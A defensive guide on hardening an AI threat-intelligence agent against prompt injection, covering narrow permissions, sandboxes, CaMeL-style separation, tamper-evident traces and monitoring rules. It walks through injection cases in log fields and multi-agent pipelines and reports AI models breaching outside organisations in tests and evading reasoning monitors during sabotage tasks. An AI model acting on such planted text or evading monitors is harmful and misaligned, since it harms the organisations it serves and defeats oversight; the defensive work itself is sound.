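An agent needs its own account. If it logs in as the duty analyst, it can do everything the analyst can do, and the logs will record the agent's actions under the analyst's name.

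OpenAI also recommends tying access to a particular task. When the 02:14 alert arrives, the surrounding software could create a digital permit that identifies the agent, the alert and the person or system that started the job. It would exchange this permit for a key that works for one service, for perhaps ten minutes, and only for records about the accounts laptop. If hostile text then led the agent to search for payroll records, the SIEM would reject the search.

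The keys should stay out of the model's context, because hostile text could make the model repeat them. The connector can instead add a key to each request after the model has written it. If malware like the LiteLLM backdoor stole short-lived keys, they would stop working within minutes, although malware that stayed on the machine might be able to request new ones. A team needs to be able to stop an agent's work in progress and also cancel the keys it has already received, because, as OpenAI points out, doing one does not accomplish the other.

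Standards for agent identity are unfinished. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI developers, notes that common login standards such as OAuth 2.0 are designed for software that behaves predictably. It lists permissions that change with each step of a task as an open research question. Meanwhile, a team can get much of the benefit by giving agents separate accounts with narrow permissions, which most services already support.

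### Read-only access and allowlists

The example agent should start with read-only access. The SIEM and the report store should enforce this through the agent's account, since a connector's own read-only setting may fail, as it did in the PostgreSQL case. A separate component can save the agent's assessment, with permission to add new reports to the store but not to change old ones.

An allowlist names the tools that the agent may call, and the software blocks all others. This also gives some protection against updates, because a new action stays blocked until someone reviews it. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain a write action in its next version.

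An agent's permission to use a tool should be limited to specific purposes. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter a new contract.

The allowlist should therefore cover arguments (the values the model fills in) as well as tools. If the software around TrendAI's ticket-sorting agent had accepted only a ticket number and one of a few priority values, it would have blocked the command that encrypted the email addresses. For the example agent, the software can check that every lookup uses an address or domain copied exactly from the alert, so that hostile text can't get a sentence from a private report into the query.

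Some tools that are safe separately become dangerous together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that can use only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injected instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The team needs to review tool combinations whenever it adds a tool.

### Network limits, sandboxes and budgets

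A firewall around the agent's machine should allow connections only to a fixed list of services the agent needs, and the model must have no way to change that list. The firewall should also restrict DNS lookups, because an attacker can receive data hidden in the domain name being looked up.

An agent restricted to a list of permitted destinations can still leak data through a permitted service, such as a support ticket's comments or a public malware scanner. The checks on tool-call arguments have to cover these routes.

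The Frontier Model Forum mentions another network control, which stops an agent from automatically fetching any web address that isn't already in a public index. For a CTI agent, this would block most links that contain a code unique to one victim. Opening such a link would alert the attacker.

The software should create a new sandbox for each suspicious file and destroy it afterwards. The sandbox should contain no keys and have no route to the team's network. The operating system, the network and the machine's settings have to provide this isolation. OpenAI notes that the software that runs an agent does not provide it by itself.

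Those settings can be wrong, even at leading AI laboratories. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. According to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, OpenAI's agents attacked another outside company the same month, also during a security test. A CTI team should therefore not assume that its own sandbox works. The team should try harmless connections from inside the sandbox to the internet, the SIEM and the report store, confirm that they all fail, and repeat the test after every change to the settings.

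The agent also needs a limit on how many calls it can make. Hostile text or an ordinary mistake can make it repeat lookups until it uses up the team's money or its quota with an outside service. The example agent needs only a handful of calls for one alert, so a limit of 20 would leave plenty of room. The team should also set a daily limit across all alerts, because an attacker can easily trigger many of them. A run that reaches its limit should stop, be marked "not analysed" and go to a person.

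None of these limits is enough on its own. Chu divides agents into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof depends on how Chu defines the layers, but the LiteLLM backdoor illustrates the point. Checks on the model's tool calls would have missed the backdoor, while a firewall that blocked unknown destinations could have stopped it from sending out the stolen keys.

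### Designs that separate reading from deciding

The limits above restrict what a misled model can do. Another approach is to keep hostile text away from the model that makes the decisions.

Hostile text is especially dangerous when it arrives early in a run. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 60.5% of the time when the hostile text came with the first tool result, 15.4% with the second and 5.9% with the third. The model was probably GPT-4o-mini, which the paper used for most of its tests. The example agent reads the alert first, so any hostile text in the alert would arrive when it is most dangerous.

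Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that limit the influence of untrusted text.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never reads their results. | Very little through tool results, but the model can't analyse anything either. |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text. | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email. |
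| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document. |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools. Another reads untrusted text and has no tools. | Change the text that the second model produces. |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before reading untrusted text, and ordinary software runs it. | Change the data that the program handles. |
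| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer. | Influence the answer through retrieved text, unless the software cleans it. |

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the agent's actions and never receives untrusted text. When it needs information from a web page, it sends a request to a second, quarantined model, and ordinary software stores the answer under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then request a lookup of VAR1, and the software fills in the real value when it runs the lookup. An instruction on the web page can still affect what VAR1 contains, but it never reaches the privileged model.

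### CaMeL and provenance labels

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends CaMeL, the privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and sends untrusted text to the quarantined model.

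The interpreter also attaches a provenance label to every value and tracks which values the program used to produce others. Before each tool call, it passes the requested action, the arguments and their labels to a policy, a piece of code that returns "allow" or "deny".

The table applies this to the accounts laptop. The policy here refuses any outside lookup that would reveal part of a restricted report.

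| Value | Source on its label | Outside lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.45 | The team's network equipment | Allowed |
| The domain in the alert | The alert, where the attacker may have chosen the text | Allowed |
| 198.51.100.20 | The partner bank's TLP:AMBER+STRICT report | Denied |
| A search phrase based on the bank's report and a public blog post | Both documents | Denied, because the phrase keeps the bank's restriction |

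Labels let the software enforce rules about where data may go, but they can't show whether a value is true. If the bank were wrong about the second address, the address would still have the same label.

Untrusted data can also influence which part of the program runs. If the program has one step for a malicious verdict and another for a harmless one, a false verdict can make the interpreter run the wrong step, but it can't add a new step.

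CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents running on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a hostile instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

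Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with a version called multi-CaMeL, in which agents send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool result, and the data keeps its labels when it passes to the next agent. A CTI team that uses several agents needs a similar rule, because a summary of a hostile log is still untrusted.

They also retested the OMNI-LEAK attack on a system in which every agent used CaMeL and GPT-5.2, and it failed in all five trials. Five trials is very few, but there is good reason to expect this result, because the database agent had fixed its plan before it read the hostile text, so the text couldn't add a query for the private table.

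### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for systems with several agents and ran 949 attack cases for each model and setup. This table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
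| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained the most from CaMeL. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so this test can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. The attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger ones adapted to the model might succeed.

On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, adding CaMeL lowered the agents' completion rates by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and Multi-CaMeL lowered their rates by less than one further point. The team also has to describe the format of every tool's results in advance, because the privileged model writes its program without seeing any of those results.

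These tests used no policies, so they measured only whether CaMeL kept control of the agents' actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun on the model MiMo-v2.5 with the policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer of its normal tasks. CaMeL's security therefore depends heavily on policies that suit the work, and a CTI team would have to write its own.

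The rerun also exposed a problem that no separation can fully solve. One task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program to do this, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions. An analyst who asks an agent to carry out the repair steps in a report creates the same problem.

AgentSys, proposed by Wen and colleagues, gives up some of CaMeL's strictness to keep the agent flexible. Before the main agent calls a tool, it lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns only a structured answer. The worker may call further tools, but if a call could change something, another model compares it with the user's request and the earlier calls, without seeing the untrusted text. If that model rejects the call, the software removes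 instruction-like passages from the text and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other designs on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini. Progent applies permission rules to each tool call, DRIFT plans the calls in advance but can approve extra ones, and IsolateGPT runs each application in its own sandbox.

| Design | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate | Tokens (units of text processed) |
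|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 1.3% | 2.37 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 6.09 million |
| IsolateGPT | 6.3% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

CaMeL lost more than half of its usefulness here, much more than Peters-Gill and colleagues found with strong models. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and it struggles to write a complete program in advance. Both groups also had an interest in the outcome, since Wen and colleagues were promoting a competing design and Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and the more favourable study. Both studies found that CaMeL blocks planted instructions very well, and the loss of usefulness with a current model is probably closer to the newer figure. CaMeL is also significantly slower than filters and prompt-level defences, according to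 *ToolFence* (2026).

Most of AgentSys's protection comes from using separate workers to keep raw text out of the main agent's context. Without the checking model and text cleaning, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time, although the agent completed fewer tasks. With those two parts but no separate workers, attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time. When another model refined the attacks against AgentSys, they succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks.

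AgentSys has a weakness that a CTI team can avoid. It checks that the worker's answer is a valid structured object, but not that each field contains the right kind of value. So a field meant for a name can contain an instruction, and the main agent will read it.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many organisations use these designs. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, which cites sources up to May 2026, mentions CaMeL as a new design and describes current practices as an early foundation. Both the brief and OpenAI's August guide give much more space to familiar measures such as sandboxes and narrow permissions. The dual-model designs have good benchmark results but no public record yet in threat intelligence work.

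### The example agent redrawn

A team can apply the same separation to the example agent without adopting CaMeL. The agent would then have two models, a reader and an actor, with ordinary software between them.

1. Software copies the address, the domain and the times from the alert. It looks up the address and the domain, and searches the store for earlier reports.
2. The reader receives one piece of untrusted text at a time, such as a report, a web page or the alert's user agent. It has no tools, and it fills in a short form.
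3. Software rejects any form with a value outside the permitted lists, then adds a provenance label saying where the text came from.
4. The actor receives the forms but never the text. It proposes a block, recommends closing the alert or sends the case to an analyst.
5. Software writes the block proposal and the STIX record from templates, using the values it copied in the first step.

The form has three fields: whether the text discusses the domain (yes or no), how the text classifies it (malicious, harmless, unclear or not stated), and a malware family from the team's list of, say, 200. These allow 2 × 4 × 200 = 1,600 answers, or about 11 bits, which is less than two characters of ordinary text. An attacker who completely controls the reader can choose one of those answers but can't fit an instruction into it.

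This arrangement also satisfies the Rule of Two. The reader handles untrusted text, some of it private, but cannot change or send anything. The actor works with private information and can make changes, but untrusted text reaches it only as choices from short lists.

| Attack | Result in the redrawn agent |
|---|---|
| A username tells the model to replace the attacker's address, as in LevelBlue's tests. | Stopped. Software copies the address from the log. |
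| A log entry imitates a repair note and contains a command, as in Shah's tests. | Stopped. Neither model can run commands. |
| A web page tells the agent to send it a partner's report. | Stopped. The reader has no network access, and software chooses the lookups. |
| Malware contains text that makes the model refuse. | The form is missing, so software marks the file "not analysed". |
| A log entry contains a forged verdict, as in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. | May succeed. "Harmless" is a permitted answer. |
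| A blog post falsely says that the domain delivers browser updates. | May succeed, for the same reason. |
| A software library contains a backdoor. | Not stopped by the separation. The team has to rely on network limits and short-lived keys. |

The last three rows show where the team needs further protection. Suppose the attacker's blog post calls the domain harmless, and the reader reports this correctly. The form is valid and the label correctly identifies a public blog, but the actor may still recommend closing the alert. This can happen even when the design works as intended, because the false statement was in the evidence.

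The software could use the provenance label to allow an alert to be closed only with support from a record that the intruder could not have written, and send every other case to an analyst. The blog post alone would then never be enough to close an alert. However, analysts would have to review many harmless alerts that the original agent would have closed correctly.

The short form also discards useful intelligence. A report on a new malware family can only produce "other" in the last field, and the actor gets no information about how the attackers got in. The reader could write a fuller summary for the analyst, and the software would store it without passing it to the actor. Hostile text could still distort that summary, so the analyst should see it beside the original. The software should also keep it out of the STIX record, where a partner's agent might read it.

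## Recording what the agent did

Even the redrawn agent can reach a wrong conclusion, and the team then has to find out why. The original example agent is simpler to investigate because one model reads everything and writes the proposal. Suppose it handles the 02:14 alert and proposes blocking 192.0.2.60, which belongs to the company's payroll provider. The analyst approves the block at 02:18, and at 08:30 the accounts department can't reach the payroll system.

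Ordinary application logs are of little help to the investigator. The firewall's log shows that the analyst added a rule, and the SIEM's log shows that the agent's account ran a search and got 14 results. Neither shows which text led the agent to switch from the address in the alert, 203.0.113.45, to a different one.

With a conventional program, a developer could read the code to find out where the second address came from. An agent's next action depends on everything in the model's context, which the software may discard when the run ends. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that faults in conventional software usually have explicit symptoms, while attacks on LLM applications cause failures that depend on context. In this case nothing crashed, and every log entry records a success. Rerunning the agent may not help,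 because the model can answer differently and the search can return different entries.

### Traces and spans

The team needs a trace, which is a linked record of every model call, tool call and result in one run. A trace consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a database search. A span records when the operation started and ended, what it involved and whether it failed. It also includes identifiers for itself, the trace and the larger operation it was part of. Software can use these identifiers to reconstruct the run in order, even if the spans came from several machines.

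OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for traces and other records of what software does. Its semantic conventions define the names and meanings of the fields, so one supplier's tools can read another's traces. The conventions for generative AI cover model calls, retrieval, agents and tool calls, and related conventions cover MCP.

These conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still marked them as "Development", and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's list of fields, *Gen AI*, shows that the project has already renamed the field for the model's provider and dropped the old one for prompt text without a direct replacement. A team should therefore store the version of the conventions with each trace, because a later search under the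 new names will miss older records.

Most of what an investigator needs is also optional under the conventions. This table combines the field list with the April 2026 rules in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Information | OpenTelemetry's rule |
|---|---|
| Kind of operation, such as a tool call | Required |
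| Agent's identifier and version | Required on agent spans, where they exist |
| Model the software asked for | Required on model and agent spans, if available |
| Model that answered | Recommended |
| Tool's name | Recommended |
| Tool's arguments and result | Off unless the team turns them on |
| Search text and the documents retrieved | Off unless the team turns them on |
| Instructions, messages and answers | Off unless the team turns them on |
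| Approver, policy decision, provenance label, sharing label | No field in the list |

By default, the spans record that a search ran but not the search terms or the results, so the tree of operations has nearly the same gap as the SIEM's log. A team can easily overlook this because one line of code is enough to start recording calls to OpenAI's models, as the database company Greptime (2026) shows, but the team has to enable content capture separately.

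OpenTelemetry's reasons for these defaults are good, because prompts and answers are large and often sensitive. For production systems, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. As of April, the project had not agreed on a common way to write those references, so each team has to choose its own.

Two other settings can leave the record incomplete. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money, which makes sense for measuring speed but would probably lose the one run that went wrong. Some can also shorten long messages, and the hostile text may be in the part they cut. A CTI team should turn both settings off for its agents.

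Recording software may also miss tools that the application runs directly, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for these by hand. A gateway, a service that passes on all traffic between an organisation's agents and its models, is a partial shortcut. In the Splunk article *Observability Challenges in Multi Agentic Environments*, Soto recommends gateways such as LiteLLM as a stopgap. But Wang, whose company sells a gateway, notes that gateways can't record local tool calls or searches that bypass them. A gateway also holds a copy of every prompt, which makes it a valuable target, and attackers put a backdoor in LiteLLM in March 2026.

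### One complete record

Soto built two multi-agent workflows, one for testing detection rules and one for customer service, and recorded what passed through them. In the security workflow, the records linked a change to the agent that made it, the step, the time, the model and a hash of the prompt. Soto found no widely adopted schema that covers such records for security purposes, so a CTI team has to add its own fields.

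In the example agent's trace, each tool call takes three steps: the model requests it, the software checks it against the team's policy, and the tool runs. This run had ten tool calls, so it had 30 steps. The table shows the records for the log search and the block proposal, with invented values and shortened hashes.

| Field | Step 12: log search | Step 30: block proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Run | R-0214 | R-0214 |
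| Requested by | Model call at step 10 | Model call at step 28 |
| Time | 02:15:07 | 02:16:02 |
| Human requester | analyst-07, on duty when alert A-5512 started the run | The same |
| Agent | cti-agent, version 3.2 | The same |
| Model | The exact version that answered | The same |
| Prompt | Triage instructions, version 14 | The same |
| Tool | SIEM search | Propose block |
| Arguments | The alert's domain, all logs, last seven days | 192.0.2.60, outgoing traffic |
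| Earlier results in the context | Steps 3, 6 and 9 | Steps 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24 and 27 |
| Hash of the result | 9f2c… | 41be… |
| Provenance label | Own logs, with some fields written by outsiders | Mixed, including text from outsiders |
| Sharing label | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Policy decision | Allowed, read-only | Needs approval |
| Approver | None needed | analyst-07, 02:18:40 |

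The result itself, here the text of 14 log entries, goes into a separate content store under its hash. Changing even one character of the text would change its hash, so the investigator can detect changes by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the one in the record.

The model row needs the version that answered because providers often accept a general model name and then choose which dated version to run. The prompt row needs a version number because the team may edit the instructions several times a month. OpenTelemetry has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version.

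Of the items in the table, an ordinary trace is most likely to omit the earlier results in the context, and the investigation depends on them. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording similar detail for retrieved documents, including each one's identifier, rank, source and age, and a hash of the passage the model received. They also suggest recording where outside text appeared in the prompt, because models may give more weight to text near the end. Wen and colleagues found that hostile text did the most damage when it arrived early in a run, so the team shouldn't assume which position matters.

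### From the block back to the log line

An investigator with these records can work backwards from the firewall.

1. The firewall rule for 192.0.2.60 has the run and step numbers in its comment field, because the software put them there when it created the rule. They lead to step 30.
2. The proposal at step 30 names 192.0.2.60, but the alert named 203.0.113.45. The investigator searches the whole run for the earliest appearance of the payroll provider's address.
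3. The address first appears in the result of step 12. The investigator fetches the 14 log entries from the content store and confirms that their hash is still 9f2c….
4. The address is in one entry, a request to the company's public web server at 01:52. Its user agent contains the suspicious domain, which is why the search returned it, and a sentence claiming that the malware's controller has moved to 192.0.2.60.
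5. The investigator opens the same entry in the SIEM and finds the same text. The connector therefore didn't add it, and whoever sent the web request wrote it.

This is strong evidence of where the address came from, because the model had no other source for it. A false verdict is harder to trace. If hostile text had made the agent call the domain harmless, the investigator couldn't assume that the first appearance of the word "harmless" was the cause.

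For a better test, the investigator can use the stored context from step 28, running the model on it several times with every tool disconnected, then repeating this with the suspicious entry removed. If the model proposes blocking the payroll provider's address in eight of ten runs with the entry and in none of ten without it, the entry almost certainly caused the block. The test needs the same model version, which the model's vendor may withdraw, so a team should run it soon after an incident.

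The model's written reasoning can suggest where to look, but it doesn't prove why the agent acted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning when testers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks.

### Following the text through several agents

The search is harder if the team has divided the job between agents. Suppose one agent searches the logs and writes a summary, and another uses the summary to propose the block. The second agent never received the user agent field, so its trace contains only the first agent's summary that the controller has moved, with no suspicious wording. In Naik and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased hostile text in much the same way before passing it on.

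The two agents' records therefore have to share an identifier. Honeycomb, which sells software for examining traces, requires every span in a conversation to carry the same conversation identifier and tells developers to give each agent a unique name. Wang notes that the MCP conventions include a way to pass the trace's identifier along with calls through a connector, although not every connector supports it.

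A shared identifier groups the records but doesn't show which text went where. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording each time an agent's output becomes input to another step. The investigator can then trace the proposal back through the summary and the search result to the web request. The summary should also keep the provenance label of the log entries.

If the first agent saved its summary in the report store, another agent might retrieve it three weeks later for a different alert. The saved report should include the number of the run that produced it, so that the investigator can open the older trace. The investigator can also search for the hash of the web server entry to find other runs that received exactly the same text.

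### Making changes to the record detectable

An intruder who knows about the trace has a reason to change it. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with such records among the attacks that a monitoring system should account for. Deleting the entry from step 12 would leave the payroll provider's address with no visible source, and the team might conclude that the model had hallucinated it.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The store calculates a hash for each new record from the record itself and the hash before it:

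h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record i, h(i) is the hash stored with it, and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Since each hash depends on the one before, changing an old record also changes every hash after it.

To illustrate the effect with a toy function, let each record r(i) be a number, let h(0) be 0, and let H be the last three digits of 7 × h(i−1) + r(i). Suppose an intruder changes the second record from 45 to 46.

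| i | Original record | Original hash | Record after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 45 | 885 | 46 | 886 |
| 3 | 310 | 505 | 310 | 512 |
| 4 | 72 | 607 | 72 | 656 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 656 at the end instead of 607. With this toy function, the intruder could hide the change by also setting the third record to 303, which brings that hash back to 505. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement record with the same hash.

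An intruder who controls the whole store can still recalculate every hash after the change. The team therefore has to copy the latest hash regularly to a system with different administrators and passwords. An auditor can then compare the copies with the chain. Records newer than the last copy remain exposed, which means about 200 records if the store receives 60,000 a day and the team copies the hash every five minutes.

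One chain should cover all runs. If each run had its own chain, an intruder could delete an entire run without breaking the other chains.

The chain can't show whether a record was true when it arrived, so the agent must have no permission to write to its own log store. Otherwise, hostile text could make the model add a false entry through an approved tool, and the chain would protect that entry like any other. The software around the model should send the records to a separate logging service that accepts new ones and has no command for changing or deleting old ones. The software should send one record before each tool call and another with the result, so that a crash during the call still leaves evidence of the attempt.

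Malware on the agent's machine could use that software's key to send false records, or block real ones. The SIEM and the firewall keep their own logs, which the investigator can compare with the trace. If the SIEM logged a search that has no matching span, the trace is incomplete. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns in the summary of a November post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Numbering the steps exposes a gap within a run, and sending a test record regularly shows whether the logging service still works. The team can set an alert for a missing step number or a missing test record.

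### How much space traces take

A hypothetical large team runs its agent 2,000 times a day, with 30 steps in each run and 20 kB of data for each step:

2,000 × 30 × 20 kB = 1,200,000 kB = 1.2 GB a day

That comes to about 438 GB a year, which would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive. A team with 100 alerts a day would need 60 MB a day for runs of the same size.

The estimate assumes that the store keeps each piece of text once. A simple recorder may save the whole context at every model call, which keeps the same log entries ten times in one run. If the context grows by 60 kB before each of ten model calls, complete copies take 60 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 3,300 kB per run instead of 600 kB, and the daily total rises from 1.2 GB to 6.6 GB. Storing text under its hash avoids this duplication, because identical text has the same hash and the record of each model call needs only a list of hashes.

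### Restricted, secret and hostile contents

The contents of the traces are a bigger burden than their size. A complete trace of the laptop's run includes the partner bank's TLP:AMBER+STRICT report. That copy has to carry the same sharing label, and only people who could open the original can be allowed to open it. A team also breaks the bank's terms if it sends complete traces to an outside monitoring company without permission. Wang describes a setting in TrueFoundry's gateway that removes prompts and answers from exported traces but keeps timings and model names. Teams still have to check any other fields they export, since a search argument alone can reveal the bank's second address.

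Traces also collect passwords and keys. Even if the agent's own keys stay out of the context, the logs it reads may contain other people's. For example, employees sometimes type a password into the username box by mistake, and the login service records it. The software should remove recognisable secrets before it stores a result. It can replace each one with a keyed hash, a fingerprint computed from the data and a secret key. The investigator can then tell that two records contained the same password without learning what it was. An ordinary hash is too weak for short or predictable values. For instance, there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and a modern computer can hash them all within minutes and look for a match.

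The software should keep the hostile text in the trace because it is evidence. However, the sentence in the web request at 01:52 can then mislead any model that reads the trace later, such as one that summarises failed runs for the morning shift or one that looks for suspicious behaviour. These models should receive trace text under the same restrictions as the original log entry, with the provenance label still attached. The example agent may also read its own old traces by accident. Many teams send all their logs to the SIEM, and if the traces go there too, the next search for the domain will return the hostile sentence again. The agent's account should therefore have no access to the traces.

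Deleting the text sooner reduces all these risks but also destroys evidence. A team can keep the short structured records for longer than the full text. If the structured part takes 1 kB of each 20 kB step, a year of structured records takes about 22 GB, and 90 days of full text add about 103 GB. The hash chain covers only the structured records, which refer to the text by its hash, so the team can delete the text without breaking the chain. Sensitive arguments belong in the content store too, because otherwise the team would still have them after deleting the text around them.

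Ninety days is only an example, and laws or contracts may require a shorter or longer period. Ninety days would be too short if the agent retrieved a false report in January, repeated it in an assessment, and relied on it again in June. The team should keep the full text of any run for as long as a block, stored report or shared indicator from that run remains in use, unless the source's terms require earlier deletion.

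## Detecting an agent that has gone wrong

At 02:16, when the example agent proposed blocking the payroll provider, its trace already showed that the proposed address was not the one in the alert. Nobody opened the trace until the accounts department complained more than six hours later. To catch such a mistake in time, the team needs software that checks records as they arrive and alerts a person when one meets a condition the team has set.

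Some checks run before a tool call, so the software can hold the call until someone reviews it. Others need the whole run, so they can only report what the agent has already done. In both cases, the alert should include the run number and the records that triggered it, so the analyst can go straight to the right part of the trace.

### The argument for monitoring

In their February 2026 position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that teams should expect their LLM applications to be compromised at some point and prepare to detect it. They base this approach on endpoint detection and response, in which software watches an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion and a team investigates what it finds.

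They find each of three alternatives insufficient alone. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, happens periodically and covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Guardrails check individual inputs, outputs or series of actions, so they can miss an attack spread across several stages of a run. Training a model to behave safely helps but does not make it perfect.

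This is a good argument for watching agents in operation, but the paper contains no experiments. It lists signals for 14 kinds of threat without measuring how often those signals would catch an attack or raise a false alarm. Guardrails already check for some of the same signals, such as suspicious phrases in a prompt, so monitoring for them would have the same weaknesses.

*What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes how Datadog monitors its internal agents with a product it sells. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates, but it reports gaps that other teams could check for. Some of Datadog's applications sent requests straight to model providers, so an inventory based on gateway traffic would have missed them. Datadog's researchers also reproduced an attack in which a malicious add-on for Claude Code stole a login token while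 the software was still preparing the prompt. The model later refused to run the add-on, but the token had already been stolen. Monitoring only the model's inputs and outputs would have missed the theft.

### Fixed rules on single tool calls

The simplest check compares a single tool call's name, arguments and account with conditions the team wrote in advance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a payment tool that normally handles less than $1,000 and receives a much larger amount. They also suggest looking for important actions with no recorded approval, and for tool results with text in a field that should contain only true or false.

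This rule would have caught the payroll mistake:

```
RULE 1: Block address not in the alert
WHEN the agent calls "propose block"
IF   the proposed address does not appear in the alert
THEN hold the proposal
     and show the analyst where the address first appeared in the run
```

The rule will also hold some good proposals, such as one to block the second address in the partner bank's report. This does little harm, because an analyst has to approve every block anyway and now gets a warning beside the unusual ones.

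A rule of this kind misses hostile text that makes the agent close an alert, because closing an alert is a normal call with normal arguments. It also misses attacks built from ordinary steps, such as a search for private data followed by a permitted lookup.

### Rules on sequences

Some calls are suspicious only because of what happened before them. A sequence rule takes the ordered records of one run and looks for a risky combination, such as reading an outsider's text and then contacting somewhere new:

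```
RULE 2: New destination after untrusted text
WHEN the agent tries to contact an outside service
IF   an earlier result in this run has a label saying outsiders wrote part of it
AND  this agent has not contacted that service in the last 90 days
THEN refuse the call
     and alert the person on duty
```

Almost every run of the example agent meets the condition about untrusted text, because the alert itself may contain an attacker's words. The rule therefore depends mostly on whether the destination is new. That works for this agent, which normally uses the same few services, but an agent that researches topics on the open web would trigger the rule constantly. The firewall should already block unknown destinations, but the rule is still useful because an attempt to reach one suggests that something in the run misled the model.

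The rule misses data that leaves through a service the agent uses every day. It also misses an attack spread over two runs, such as when the agent stores a false report in one and relies on it in the other.

Levine and colleagues describe a different combination, in which a monitor flags a prompt as an attempt to extract data and a tool returns sensitive data in the same session. They limited this rule to credentials and certain kinds of personal data, because an agent may handle email addresses in its normal work. They warn that a match doesn't prove that data left the company. An investigator still needs a record of the data appearing in an answer or going to an unauthorised destination.

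### A baseline for each agent

A statistical baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour, and the monitor flags runs that differ too much from it. Suppose the example agent's last 1,000 runs averaged ten tool calls, with a standard deviation of two. A threshold of three standard deviations above the average would flag runs with more than 16 calls. This would catch an agent that is stuck in a loop or behaves differently after a connector update, but it would miss a hostile log entry that changes the verdict without changing the number of calls.

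In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) shows that attacks are much easier to detect when the detector has the contents of an agent's tool calls and their results. Zavrak trained detectors on labelled sessions and measured how well they ranked attacked sessions above normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments scored 0.64, while one given the contents scored 0.92. The attacks had mostly changed what the calls contained rather than which tools the agent used.

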